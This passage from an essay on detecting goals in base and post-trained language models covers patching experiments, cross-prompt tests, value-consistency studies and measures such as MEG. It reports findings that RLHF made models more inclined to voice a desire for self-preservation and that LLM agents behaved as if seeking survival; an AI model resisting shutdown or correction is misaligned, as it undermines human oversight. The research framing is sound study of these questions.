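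But a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. The researchers tested for this with activation patching. They took a second grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, so that a different move was correct, and copied activations from the model's run on that grid into its run on the first. When they patched one layer at a time, the move never changed in 456 attempts. When they patched all layers at once, the move always changed, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. As a control, they patched between grids with the same correct move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

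The information that determines the move may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest. But patching every layer just before the answer replaces nearly everything that produces the answer, so we would expect the move to change. The result is weak evidence that the decoded map in particular guides the model, and Arghal and colleagues call the causal link an open challenge.

### Running the test on a base model

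Both experiments gave instructions to post-trained models. A base model might continue the same instructions with more instructions, or with a forum user's complaint about the puzzle. Testing a base model therefore requires a prompt in which the task is already under way, such as a transcript or a story.

Researchers have found several ways to measure the abilities of base models. *APTBench* (2025) puts worked examples, usually three, before each question, because base models often struggle to follow instructions and formats. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gives the base model the first few steps of a post-trained model's transcript, checked to make sure they don't give away the solution, and has it continue from there. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) takes a successful transcript of a programming task and finds the decisive step, the earliest point at which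 the work passes the task's tests. It then tests the base model at that step, with the correct action and some wrong ones prepared in advance.

These methods could provide the estimate of ability needed for Everitt and colleagues' formula, but they are riskier as tests for goals. If a post-trained model wrote the opening of a transcript, a base model that continues in the same manner may be copying goal-seeking that post-training produced. Using a transcript of a person at work would avoid this particular problem.

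With a base model, experimenters also need to estimate ability with the same character in the prompt, or the character's clumsiness will look like a lack of interest in the goal. If the prompt is the diary of a man who is always getting lost, a good predictor will have him take wrong turns, even if the network could find the shortest route under a different prompt. Care and patience also depend on the prompt. People who write about measuring blocks seldom record twenty readings, so a base model predicting such a text may stop after two.

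A base model may also stop before the task is finished because the text could plausibly end there. After six moves through a maze, it might write "The End", begin another exercise or produce the token that marks the end of a document. If a person did this, they would seem to be giving up. Everitt and colleagues excluded the occasional runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps. With a base model, such runs could be common enough that the result would depend on whether they were excluded.

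One solution is to have a program write the environment's side of the transcript and to look only at the network's probabilities for the next move. Suppose the network gives "up" a probability of 0.30, "right" 0.10, and "down" and "left" 0.02 each, with the other 0.56 going to text that isn't a move. "Up" then has 0.30 / 0.44, or 68 percent, of the probability given to moves. The experimenters can compare that share with the optimal policy and study separately how often the text ends. Arghal and colleagues couldn't rely on such probabilities, because once GPT-OSS-20B has settled on a move in its reasoning, the probability of that move is close to 1. A base model that writes the move directly doesn't have this problem.

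### What behavior cannot settle

Even if a system passes every version of the test, its behavior so far may not determine what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that favor the observer. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to turn out best, and that it is right about the effects of each action in familiar circumstances. They also assume that the observer has all the data she could want from those circumstances and, in the main results, knows what the agent is trying to maximize.

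Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, A cures 40 percent of patients and B cures 60 percent. Two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. Now every patient also receives a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The system's choice depends on its theory of how the treatments work, and Bellot and colleagues construct two theories that fit the data equally well. According to one, A would now cure 20 percent of patients and B 80 percent. According to the other, A would cure 80 percent and B 40 percent. The observer can't tell which theory the system has, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose.

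They also prove exactly when an observer can rule an action out. In a simple case like this one, she can rule out action $d^*$ if and only if there is another action $d$ such that

$$P_d(Y=1, Z=z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Y=1, Z=z) + P_{d^*}(Z \neq z)$$

where $Y=1$ means that the patient recovers and $Z=z$ is the condition that the change imposes, here healthy blood pressure. The left side is the worst case for $d$, in which nobody who lacked healthy blood pressure before would recover with it. The right side is the best case for $d^*$, in which all of them would. To rule out A, the observer compares B's worst case, 0.4, with A's best case, 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. To rule out B, she compares A's worst case, 0.2, with B's best case, 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The inequality fails both times, so she can rule out neither.

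Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent and the observer know only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behavior rules out any action. Prediction is also harder if the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes something only correlated with what the observer measures. The stronger the correlation she can assume, the more she can infer. If she can assume nothing about the correlation, she can infer nothing about what the agent will do in new circumstances.

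So doing well on 300 grids and their rotations and reflections is strong evidence that a model will do well on more grids of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about a grid with one-way doors, and weaker still about a task without a grid. The theorems apply less directly to base models, because they assume an agent that maximizes something, and whether a base model does so is part of what is in dispute. A base model's behavior in new circumstances might still be predictable from how similar texts usually continue, but not just from its having passed the test.

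### After a pass

Suppose a base model continues the castaway's diary and passes the test. The castaway finds new ways to signal when the wood is wet, leaves the gold on the beach, and fails only when he lacks the skill or is wrong about where the ships sail. It is then fair to conclude that the outputs pursue rescue under this prompt and in circumstances like those tested.

The test doesn't identify what the goal belongs to. The castaway, the run, the implied author and the network are all present in every trial, and a goal belonging to any of them could produce the same diary entries, so repeating the test with more obstacles won't distinguish between them. Distinguishing between them requires other prompts, in which the castaway doesn't appear.

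## Changing the prompt to see whether the goal stays

When experimenters replace the castaway's diary with another text, the network stays the same, but the castaway, the run and the implied author are gone. If the network itself aims to get people off islands, some trace of that aim should appear even in texts where nobody is stranded, whereas an aim that belonged only to the castaway should disappear with him.

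If the goal disappears under even a few well-chosen prompts, that is strong evidence against it being a goal of the network, because such a goal should hold whatever the prompt says. It is weaker evidence for a goal of the network if the goal stays under a thousand prompts, since things other than goals can also stay the same across prompts.

### What to change

The smallest change is to the wording. The experimenters might rephrase the diary's opening or tell it in the third person, while keeping the castaway and his wish for rescue. If the goal-seeking stops, it depended on the exact wording and probably wasn't much of a goal, even for the character.

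Next they can change the character, perhaps to a hermit who rowed to the island on purpose and hopes nobody finds him. They can also keep the castaway and change the genre to a satire or an insurance report. This helps separate the castaway's goals from the implied author's, because a satire's author may want him to look ridiculous while he still wants to go home.

The last prompts, such as a tide table or a weather forecast for the island, have no character at all. A network with a standing drive toward rescue might forecast calmer seas than the weather records justify. Far-fetched as that sounds, a goal of the network would imply this kind of effect.

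| Change to the prompt | Goal of the character | Goal of the implied author | Goal of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording only | stays | stays | stays |
| New character, same author | goes | stays | stays |
| Same character, new author and genre | stays | goes | stays |
| No character, new author | goes | goes | stays |

Running the same prompts on a base model and its post-trained version can show which stage of training a tendency came from, but the two models normally receive text in different formats. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It examines the habit of agreeing with an opinion the user has voiced, in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version. The base model has no chat format, so the researchers gave it plain text to continue, without pronouns. They then ran the post-trained model on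 the same pronoun-free phrasing, so that a difference in phrasing couldn't explain a difference in results.

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. The ten early heads that mattered most in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Post-training seems to have strengthened something the base model already had. But the chat format also differed between the two models, which may account for some of the gap.

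*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) goes further by testing the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the same scenarios, prompts and scoring. It varies the perspective, framing and amount of pressure in the prompt, which comes close to the design described here. The paper calls this comparison exploratory because it covers only one family of models. Using identical prompts also has a drawback, because a prompt that is natural for an assistant may be an odd piece of text for a base model to continue.

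### What the coin flip tested

The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues has several features of a good cross-prompt test. They took the five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers most and the five it likes least, according to Anthropic's earlier measurements, and paired each preferred task with each dispreferred one. Heads stood for the preferred task in one version of each pair and for the other task in the second version, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 inputs. They scored each input by

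$$p = \frac{P(\text{preferred side})}{P(\text{heads}) + P(\text{tails})}$$

In the example with 88 percent for heads and 1 percent for tails, $p$ is 0.88 / 0.89, or about 0.99. The formula leaves out the other 11 percent, which went to continuations that name neither side.

A fair coin lands on each side with probability $p = 0.5$, so any steady departure from that needs an explanation, and no character in the text controls how the coin lands. Swapping the sides also rules out a simple preference for the word "heads". Besides the preference for certain tasks, the post-trained model showed another of the Assistant's habits outside the Assistant's own lines. When Marks and colleagues gave it the beginning of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in the text, it changed the subject every time.

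Three explanations predict the same results on these 50 inputs: the network has a preference of its own, it is writing a story in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits are leaking into the output. Each puts the preference in a different place, but more coin flips of this kind wouldn't tell them apart.

The base model's $p$ was typically around 0.5, so the post-trained model's tendency to favor the harmless result more likely comes from post-training than from human text. If people who write about flipping a coin between a harmless task and a monstrous one usually reported the harmless result, the base model would have favored it too, because it learned from human text.

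But Marks and colleagues chose the tasks based on what Claude likes, so they tested the base model only for the Assistant's preferences. A base model that favored dramatic outcomes, or long documents over short ones, could still average 0.5 across these pairs of tasks.

An even split may also mean that a model has failed to follow the question. *Geometry of Values* (2026) gave ethical dilemmas with two possible answers to Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which it lists under the names of the base versions. The models' choices between values were near 50 percent, and they usually picked whichever option came first. They mostly weren't doing the task, so the even split doesn't mean they weighed the values and found them equal.

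The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is presumably far more capable, but it could have treated the flip as an ordinary coin flip without connecting the two sides to the two tasks. To test this, the experimenters could add a sentence in which the user admits to rigging the coin in favor of the harmless task. If the base model then favors the matching side, it can connect the sides to the tasks, and its even split in the original experiment is more likely to reflect indifference between the tasks.

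The same method could test for other goals. For example, the story could have David and Linda flip a coin for the vice-president's job. A network that aimed at the success of its main characters should make David win more than half the time when the story is told from his point of view, and Linda when it is told from hers. We would have to compare the results with coin flips in human fiction, because novelists don't choose the outcomes at random.

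### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues offer a different kind of repeated test, which keeps the prompt the same and repeats the random draw. Someone plays twenty questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object without naming it. The chatbot answers yes or no to each question. When the player gives up, it says the object was, say, a teapot, which fits all its answers. The player then regenerates that last reply, and this time the chatbot names a thimble, which fits just as well.

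A person who had picked a teapot at the start wouldn't reveal a different object. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot hadn't picked anything. Each answer ruled out some objects, and at the reveal the chatbot drew one from those left. They think the same is true of the characters it plays. They offer the game as an argument and don't report how often the object changes. ChatGPT is post-trained, but the argument relies only on random sampling, so it should apply to base models too.

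The game may show only that the choice wasn't stored, rather than that no choice was made. If a player picked a teapot, forgot it at once and had to work out from her own answers what it could have been, she would fail the test too, even though she had made a choice. Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could easily write the object down in a monologue hidden from the person guessing. It would then name the same object every time, with the same weights as before.

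Unlike the forgetful player, the network can use activations from earlier steps in later ones, so it could store a choice without writing it in the text. Generating the last reply again leaves those activations unchanged, so if they had fixed the object, the network would have named the same one again. If it names a different object, the text and activations up to that point had not determined the answer.

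It is still possible that the network leaned strongly toward one object. Suppose it gives the teapot a probability of 0.6, the thimble 0.3 and a spoon 0.1. Two draws will then name different objects with a probability of

$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$$

So the object will change more than half the time even though the network clearly favors one object. A single changed answer shows that the network wasn't fully committed to an object, but measuring how strongly it favors one takes many samples.

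The prompt also leaves the object in the game open. A castaway's longing for rescue is written into the diary's opening lines, so it stays no matter how often the experimenters regenerate the rest. A lasting preference of the network would be in the probabilities themselves. If the network favored teapots in every game, with every player, the experimenters would need to change the prompt to find the pattern, because redrawing the answer wouldn't reveal it.

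Another example from Shanahan and colleagues complicates any test of this kind. They imagine a base model prompted to play a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. The same goal therefore leads him to answer the same question differently for each customer. When a goal calls for saying different things to different people, consistent answers are a poor measure of whether the goal stays the same.

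### Do stated values survive a change of prompt?

Most research on this subject has nevertheless measured answers, usually to questions about values. In an early example, reported by Shanahan and colleagues, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation. If the training strengthened this tendency, the models must already have expressed it to some extent. But saying that one wants to survive is very different from acting to survive, and a dialogue already sets up a speaker who might plausibly say it.

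Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared base models with their post-trained versions directly. They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in four languages, and checked whether a model gave similar answers to paraphrases of a question and to different questions on one topic. Someone who finds euthanasia morally acceptable, for example, will often want it to be legal. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and compared the probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

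$$D(P, P') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P'(c)\log\frac{P'(c)}{M(c)}$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities of each answer $c$ to two questions, and $M$ is their average. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. For a set of questions, Moore and colleagues found the distribution closest to all of the model's answers and averaged the answers' distances from it. With two possible answers, the worst possible score is about 0.46.

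| English questions on U.S. topics | Average inconsistency within a topic | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The base models were more consistent than their post-trained versions, except that the post-trained Llama 3 did better than its base model on paraphrases. Like people, the post-trained models were consistent on some topics and inconsistent on others. The post-trained Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while its base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2.

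These scores don't show that base models have firmer values than assistants, because a model can score well without committing to any answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between "support" and "oppose" on every question gets a perfect score of 0. A model that leans 60 to 40 toward support on half the questions about a topic and 60 to 40 toward opposition on the rest would score only about 0.07, even though its favored answer keeps changing. (This figure uses the square root of the divergence, because that reproduces the maximum of 0.46.) The base Llama 3 scored 0.07 on its most consistent topic. A low score could come from settled opinions or from hardly any opinions, and the averages can't distinguish them. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for having a value but not sufficient.

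Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made a much stronger claim, that large language models have developed coherent value systems. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and asked about each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce its choices:

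$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

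The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels or put the question after a long software log.

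These results are evidence that something stays the same when the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues also changed the character, which is a more useful test here. They told a model that it was a particular politician and calculated its utilities again. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. The network was the same each time, so at least some of what the utilities describe belongs to the character. The values they found without naming a politician may therefore belong to the Assistant, the character a post-trained model plays when nobody asks for another.

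Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, so their study doesn't measure what base models value. They suspect that pretraining explains some of the pattern, because large models from different developers have similar utilities and learned from overlapping text. Similar post-training could also produce this resemblance, and testing base models would help decide between the two explanations.

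Their most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by country, trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the country comparison with two response scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favored some countries. When the scale had an added midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries came out equal.

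The forced choices may still reflect a slight lean, since Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option would have canceled out. GPT-4o may also have learned in post-training to say that all lives are equal, whatever its other tendencies. But a lean that vanishes when the model is allowed not to choose is weak evidence for a goal, since we would expect a system trying to save Japanese lives first to use the scale to do that.

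Khan and colleagues also ran broader tests on five post-trained models. Reversing the order of the answer options in survey questions, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often moved the models' answers by more than countries typically differ in human surveys. In another test, the models compared cover letters written to express different cultural values. Telling them to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed their ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

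This is compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid will be high as long as the big differences remain. The survey questions and cover letters called for finer judgments, where a small change in the prompt can change the answer. A model may rank the very good and the very bad consistently but have unstable opinions about nearly everything in between. Almost any human writer would also agree with the stable part of the ranking.

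### What the base model contributes

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten reward models, which score replies so that developers can train assistants on the scores. Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model. The reward models made from Meta's Llama models favored language about agency (roughly, getting ahead), while those made from Google's Gemma models favored language about communion (getting along with others).

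The difference remained when the researchers used the same preference data and training procedure for both models, and they traced it to the probabilities of the original pretrained models. This is good evidence that two base models can have different leanings and that these can survive a lot of further training. It counts against treating a base model as neutral material that gets all its values from later training. It doesn't yet show that Llama's base model has goals, because a network trained on more text about ambition could lean the same way.

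Post-training doesn't push all base models in the same direction either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on cases where a person's preferences conflict with a culture's norms. Post-training moved Llama the furthest toward allowing personal preferences and moved Qwen slightly the same way, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more inclined to follow the culture. Researchers therefore can't work out what a base model favors by subtracting a standard effect of post-training from an assistant's values.

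### A goal or a statistic of the text

If a tendency does appear under every prompt the experimenters try, it is most likely to be a tendency to seek survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive, without giving them survival as an objective. They still behaved as if they wanted to survive, although some looked after themselves while others made sacrifices for the group or put reproduction first. The paper attributes this to the large amount of reasoning about survival in human writing, which models absorb as they learn to predict it. Before attributing the behavior to pretraining, one would want to see it in base models as well.

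If this explanation is right, a base model will write characters who try to stay alive in adventure stories, hospital dramas and diaries alike. That pattern would fit the constant-goal claim, on which a single goal holds under every prompt. Pretraining also rewards it, because most people in most texts would rather not die, so a network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would show the same pattern. Consistency across prompts is therefore not enough to show a goal. The same network would use verbs under every prompt, and nobody thinks it has a goal of using them.

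As with David's promotion, a better test is to compare how often the network's characters succeed with how often human authors' characters do. If the network aims at survival, it should still favor survival to some degree in texts where survival is out of place, such as the life of a martyr.

### Comparing the network with human authors

In a hypothetical test, experimenters collect human-written passages that the network never saw in training, in which a character must choose between saving himself and dying for something else. They cut each passage off just before the choice and have the network continue it. People who don't know which endings are human-written then record what the character chose in each.

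| Kind of text | Survival chosen by human authors' characters | By network A's characters | By network B's characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure novels | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Stories of a last stand | 20% | 21% | 45% |
| Lives of martyrs | 5% | 6% | 30% |

Network A shows no appreciable tendency to favor survival. With 1,000 passages of each kind, chance alone would often produce differences of one or two percentage points. Network A's characters choose survival in most adventure novels, so someone who tested only that genre might think the network had a goal. But in genres where characters are expected to go to their deaths, its characters do so almost as often as the human authors' characters.

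Network B does suggest a pull. Its characters choose survival more often than the human authors' characters in every kind of text, and in the last-stand stories the gap is more than ten times what chance would typically produce. Pretraining works against such a gap. If human authors choose survival at a rate $p$ and the network predicts it at a rate $q$, the extra log-loss for each choice is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

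For the last-stand stories, with $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.45$, the penalty is 0.14. Training should shrink this penalty if such choices are common in the training text, so a pull like network B's would be more likely to last in rare kinds of text.

Sampling temperature and poor modeling could also make the network's rates differ from the human ones. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the random draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If a single token decides the character's fate, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and a temperature of 2 takes their square root. A network that doesn't distinguish a martyr's life from an adventure novel will have rates closer to the average for all the texts, here 35 percent. The next table shows what each would do to a network with no pull toward survival.

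| Kind of text | Human rate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Halfway to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure novels | 80% | 94% | 67% | 57.5% |
| Stories of a last stand | 20% | 6% | 33% | 27.5% |
| Lives of martyrs | 5% | 0.3% | 19% | 20% |

None of these raises all three rates, as network B's did, so none can explain its results alone, though they could explain part of the results. A simple pull toward survival would multiply the odds by roughly the same factor in every kind of text, but network B's odds rose by a factor of 2.25 in adventure novels and about 8 in lives of martyrs. Perhaps it has a moderate pull and also confuses martyrs with ordinary heroes. Sampling at a temperature of 1 removes the first problem, and checking whether the network can name the genre of each passage helps with the second.

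Mismatched text is harder to deal with because it can produce any pattern. If the human rates come from medieval lives of saints while the network's prompts read like modern retellings, the network may be predicting correctly when its continuations let more characters live. The experimenters should therefore take the prompts from the same passages whose endings they count. Even then, a network trained mostly on recent popular fiction may predict more rescues than the held-out passages contain. With an open model, the experimenters could reduce this problem by choosing held-out passages with the same mix of sources as the training text.

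If the gap remains after all of these checks, it may still be a systematic mistake. Network B might have learned that narrators survive, since first-person narrators have usually lived through their stories, and might apply this rule even to a martyr's last letter. The experimenters could separate the passages by whether the character in danger is the narrator. They could also change the obstacles again, so that the character can live only by keeping quiet in some passages and only by speaking up in others. If the extra survivals occur only among narrators, the rule about narrators explains them. If minor characters also survive too often, by whatever means each passage allows, the case that the network itself has a goal becomes much stronger.

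## Asking whether a goal explains the outputs best

Either a pull toward survival or a mistaken rule that narrators live could explain why Network B's characters survive too often. In an intentional-stance test, experimenters compare explanations like these. They write a description of the system that attributes a goal to it, along with the best descriptions that don't, and compare how well each predicts the outputs.

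A behavioral test doesn't check whether a goal explains the behavior better than another description does. A thermostat would pass a simple behavioral test, because when someone opens a window it heats the room until the temperature is back to normal. But the rule "heat whenever the room is colder than the setting" predicts the same behavior as saying that the thermostat wants a warm room, and it is just as short, so adding the goal explains nothing more. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) note that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artifact that can support the intentional stance. They think it is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

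### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's construction, as when we work out where a thrown stone will land. From the design stance, we assume that the thing works as it is supposed to, so we don't need to open an alarm clock to predict that it will ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we predict what the thing will do from what it wants. We can guess when a neighbor who wants to catch the 8:05 train will leave home without knowing anything about her neurons.

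We can take all three stances toward a base model. The physical stance means carrying out the arithmetic on billions of weights, which gives the right probabilities but is impractical by hand. From the design stance, we reason that pretraining fitted the network to continue text as people do, so we predict its output from how similar texts usually continue. From the intentional stance, we say that the network, a character or an implied author wants something.

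For a base model, the main comparison is between the design stance and the intentional stance. Predicting outputs better than a person could by working through the model's arithmetic is a weak test of a goal attribution. The attribution also has to predict better than a design-stance explanation such as "stories like this usually end this way".

### Real patterns and charitable interpreters

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) uses an argument about compression to show how goals could be more than convenient fictions, even if attributing them is only a way of making predictions. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Recording it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes but a random 10 percent have the wrong color, describing the stripes and then listing the errors takes only about 422 bits plus a sentence about the stripes. If half the dots have the wrong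 color, describing the stripes saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He thought that beliefs and desires are noisy patterns of this sort in what people do, and that someone who ignored them would miss something real.

Donald Davidson reached a related view by asking how we could understand a speaker whose language we don't know at all. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he argued that we have to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, and can only begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and right, an assumption known as the principle of charity. He concluded that if we can't interpret a creature as having largely consistent and true beliefs, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything.

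Davidson's requirement favors attributing beliefs and desires to a character or an implied author, and it counts against attributing them to the network. Someone who tried to interpret all of a base model's output as the speech of one person would fail quickly, because the same network produces arguments for and against every position in its training text. A single diary generated by the network is much easier to interpret that way.

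Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, group Dennett and Davidson together as interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A goal then doesn't require consciousness or a particular internal state. On this view, passing an intentional-stance test constitutes having a goal, rather than just providing indirect evidence of one. Other philosophers can still use the test, but they will also want to know what produces the behavior.

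### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if it is best described by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is best described by something it is trying to maximize. They begin with equal odds and apply Bayes' rule to the observed behavior:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

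Here $M_g$ is the probability of the behavior averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the device rules. A goal can score highly even if the behavior includes some mistakes, because the calculation allows for agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal move.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid that contained four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. A device rule could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows about $4^{24}$ rules. The researchers chose the triangle's movements themselves, so the experiment tests the method rather than any trained network. The table gives each description's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path, in nats. Lower scores are better.

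| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path, the agent description is more than 900 times as likely as the device description, a difference of 6.85 nats. The slow path to a balloon also counts as agency, because a device rule doesn't easily explain how the triangle reached the balloon at all.

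The results depend on which descriptions are compared. The list of goals didn't include staying near walls, though an observer might say that the wall-following triangle wants to do that. The list of devices matters just as much. Orseau and colleagues point out that if any computer program can count as a device, then one such program is a planner with a goal written into it. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planner, however long the observer watches.

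Orseau and colleagues explicitly set the design stance aside. This hardly matters for a triangle, but for a base model it excludes the strongest rival to a goal-based explanation. A fair version of their test would include devices of the form "continue the text as a human author would", which predict text much better than a rule with 24 entries.

### How far a mouse is after the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much attributing a goal improves predictions over random guessing. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves toward it with probability 0.8.

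To calculate MEG, the experimenters first choose a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. They then construct a range of imaginary mice that differ in how reliably they get cheese, from one that always does to one that never does. Each imaginary mouse behaves as randomly as its success rate allows, so that the model adds no assumptions beyond the goal. The imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one determines the score:

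$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the real mouse's policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of imaginary policies for the utility function $U$, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the mouse knows when it makes that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over what the real mouse does.

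With only one decision, the imaginary mice choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ sets how strongly the mouse responds to it. Setting $\beta$ to $\ln 2$ gives the two options weights of 2 and 0.5, or odds of four to one, which matches the real mouse. The average log-probability of the real mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the real mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

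MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They defend the score as a measure of how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

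If the experimenters don't know the goal, they can search through many utility functions and keep the best score. But they have to restrict which outcomes the utility functions may refer to. If a utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs wouldn't reveal much.

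This warning is hard to follow in tests on base models, which only output text. The outcome has to be something the text describes, such as whether the castaway leaves the island, and something other than the network has to determine how his actions turn out. Otherwise the network writes both the signal fire and the ship that sees it, and we can't tell whether he was rescued because he chose a good action or because the plot happened to favor him. MEG also requires experimenters to try other policies in the same environment, so it would be useful here too to have a program write the environment's side of the transcript, as in the single-prompt test.

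### The miser and the monk

To see what these measures imply for a base model, suppose half its prompts begin a story about a miser and half begin a story about a monk who has sworn to live in poverty. In each story, the character finds a purse on the road and either takes the money or leaves it. The model gives taking the money a probability of 0.9 for the miser and 0.1 for the monk.

Someone who says that the network wants money has to make one prediction for both kinds of story, because a goal of the network doesn't change with the prompt. The best single prediction is 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. It costs $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats a choice, which is exactly what random guessing costs. The description "the character wants what the prompt implies" predicts 0.9 for the miser and 0.1 for the monk, at a cost of

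$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.325$$

nats a choice. The table adds a version in which the network's supposed greed is as strong as the miser's, and a description from the design stance.

| Description | Prediction for the miser | Prediction for the monk | Cost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| The network wants money, with the best-fitting strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
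| The network wants money as much as the miser does | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.204 |
| The character wants what the prompt implies | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
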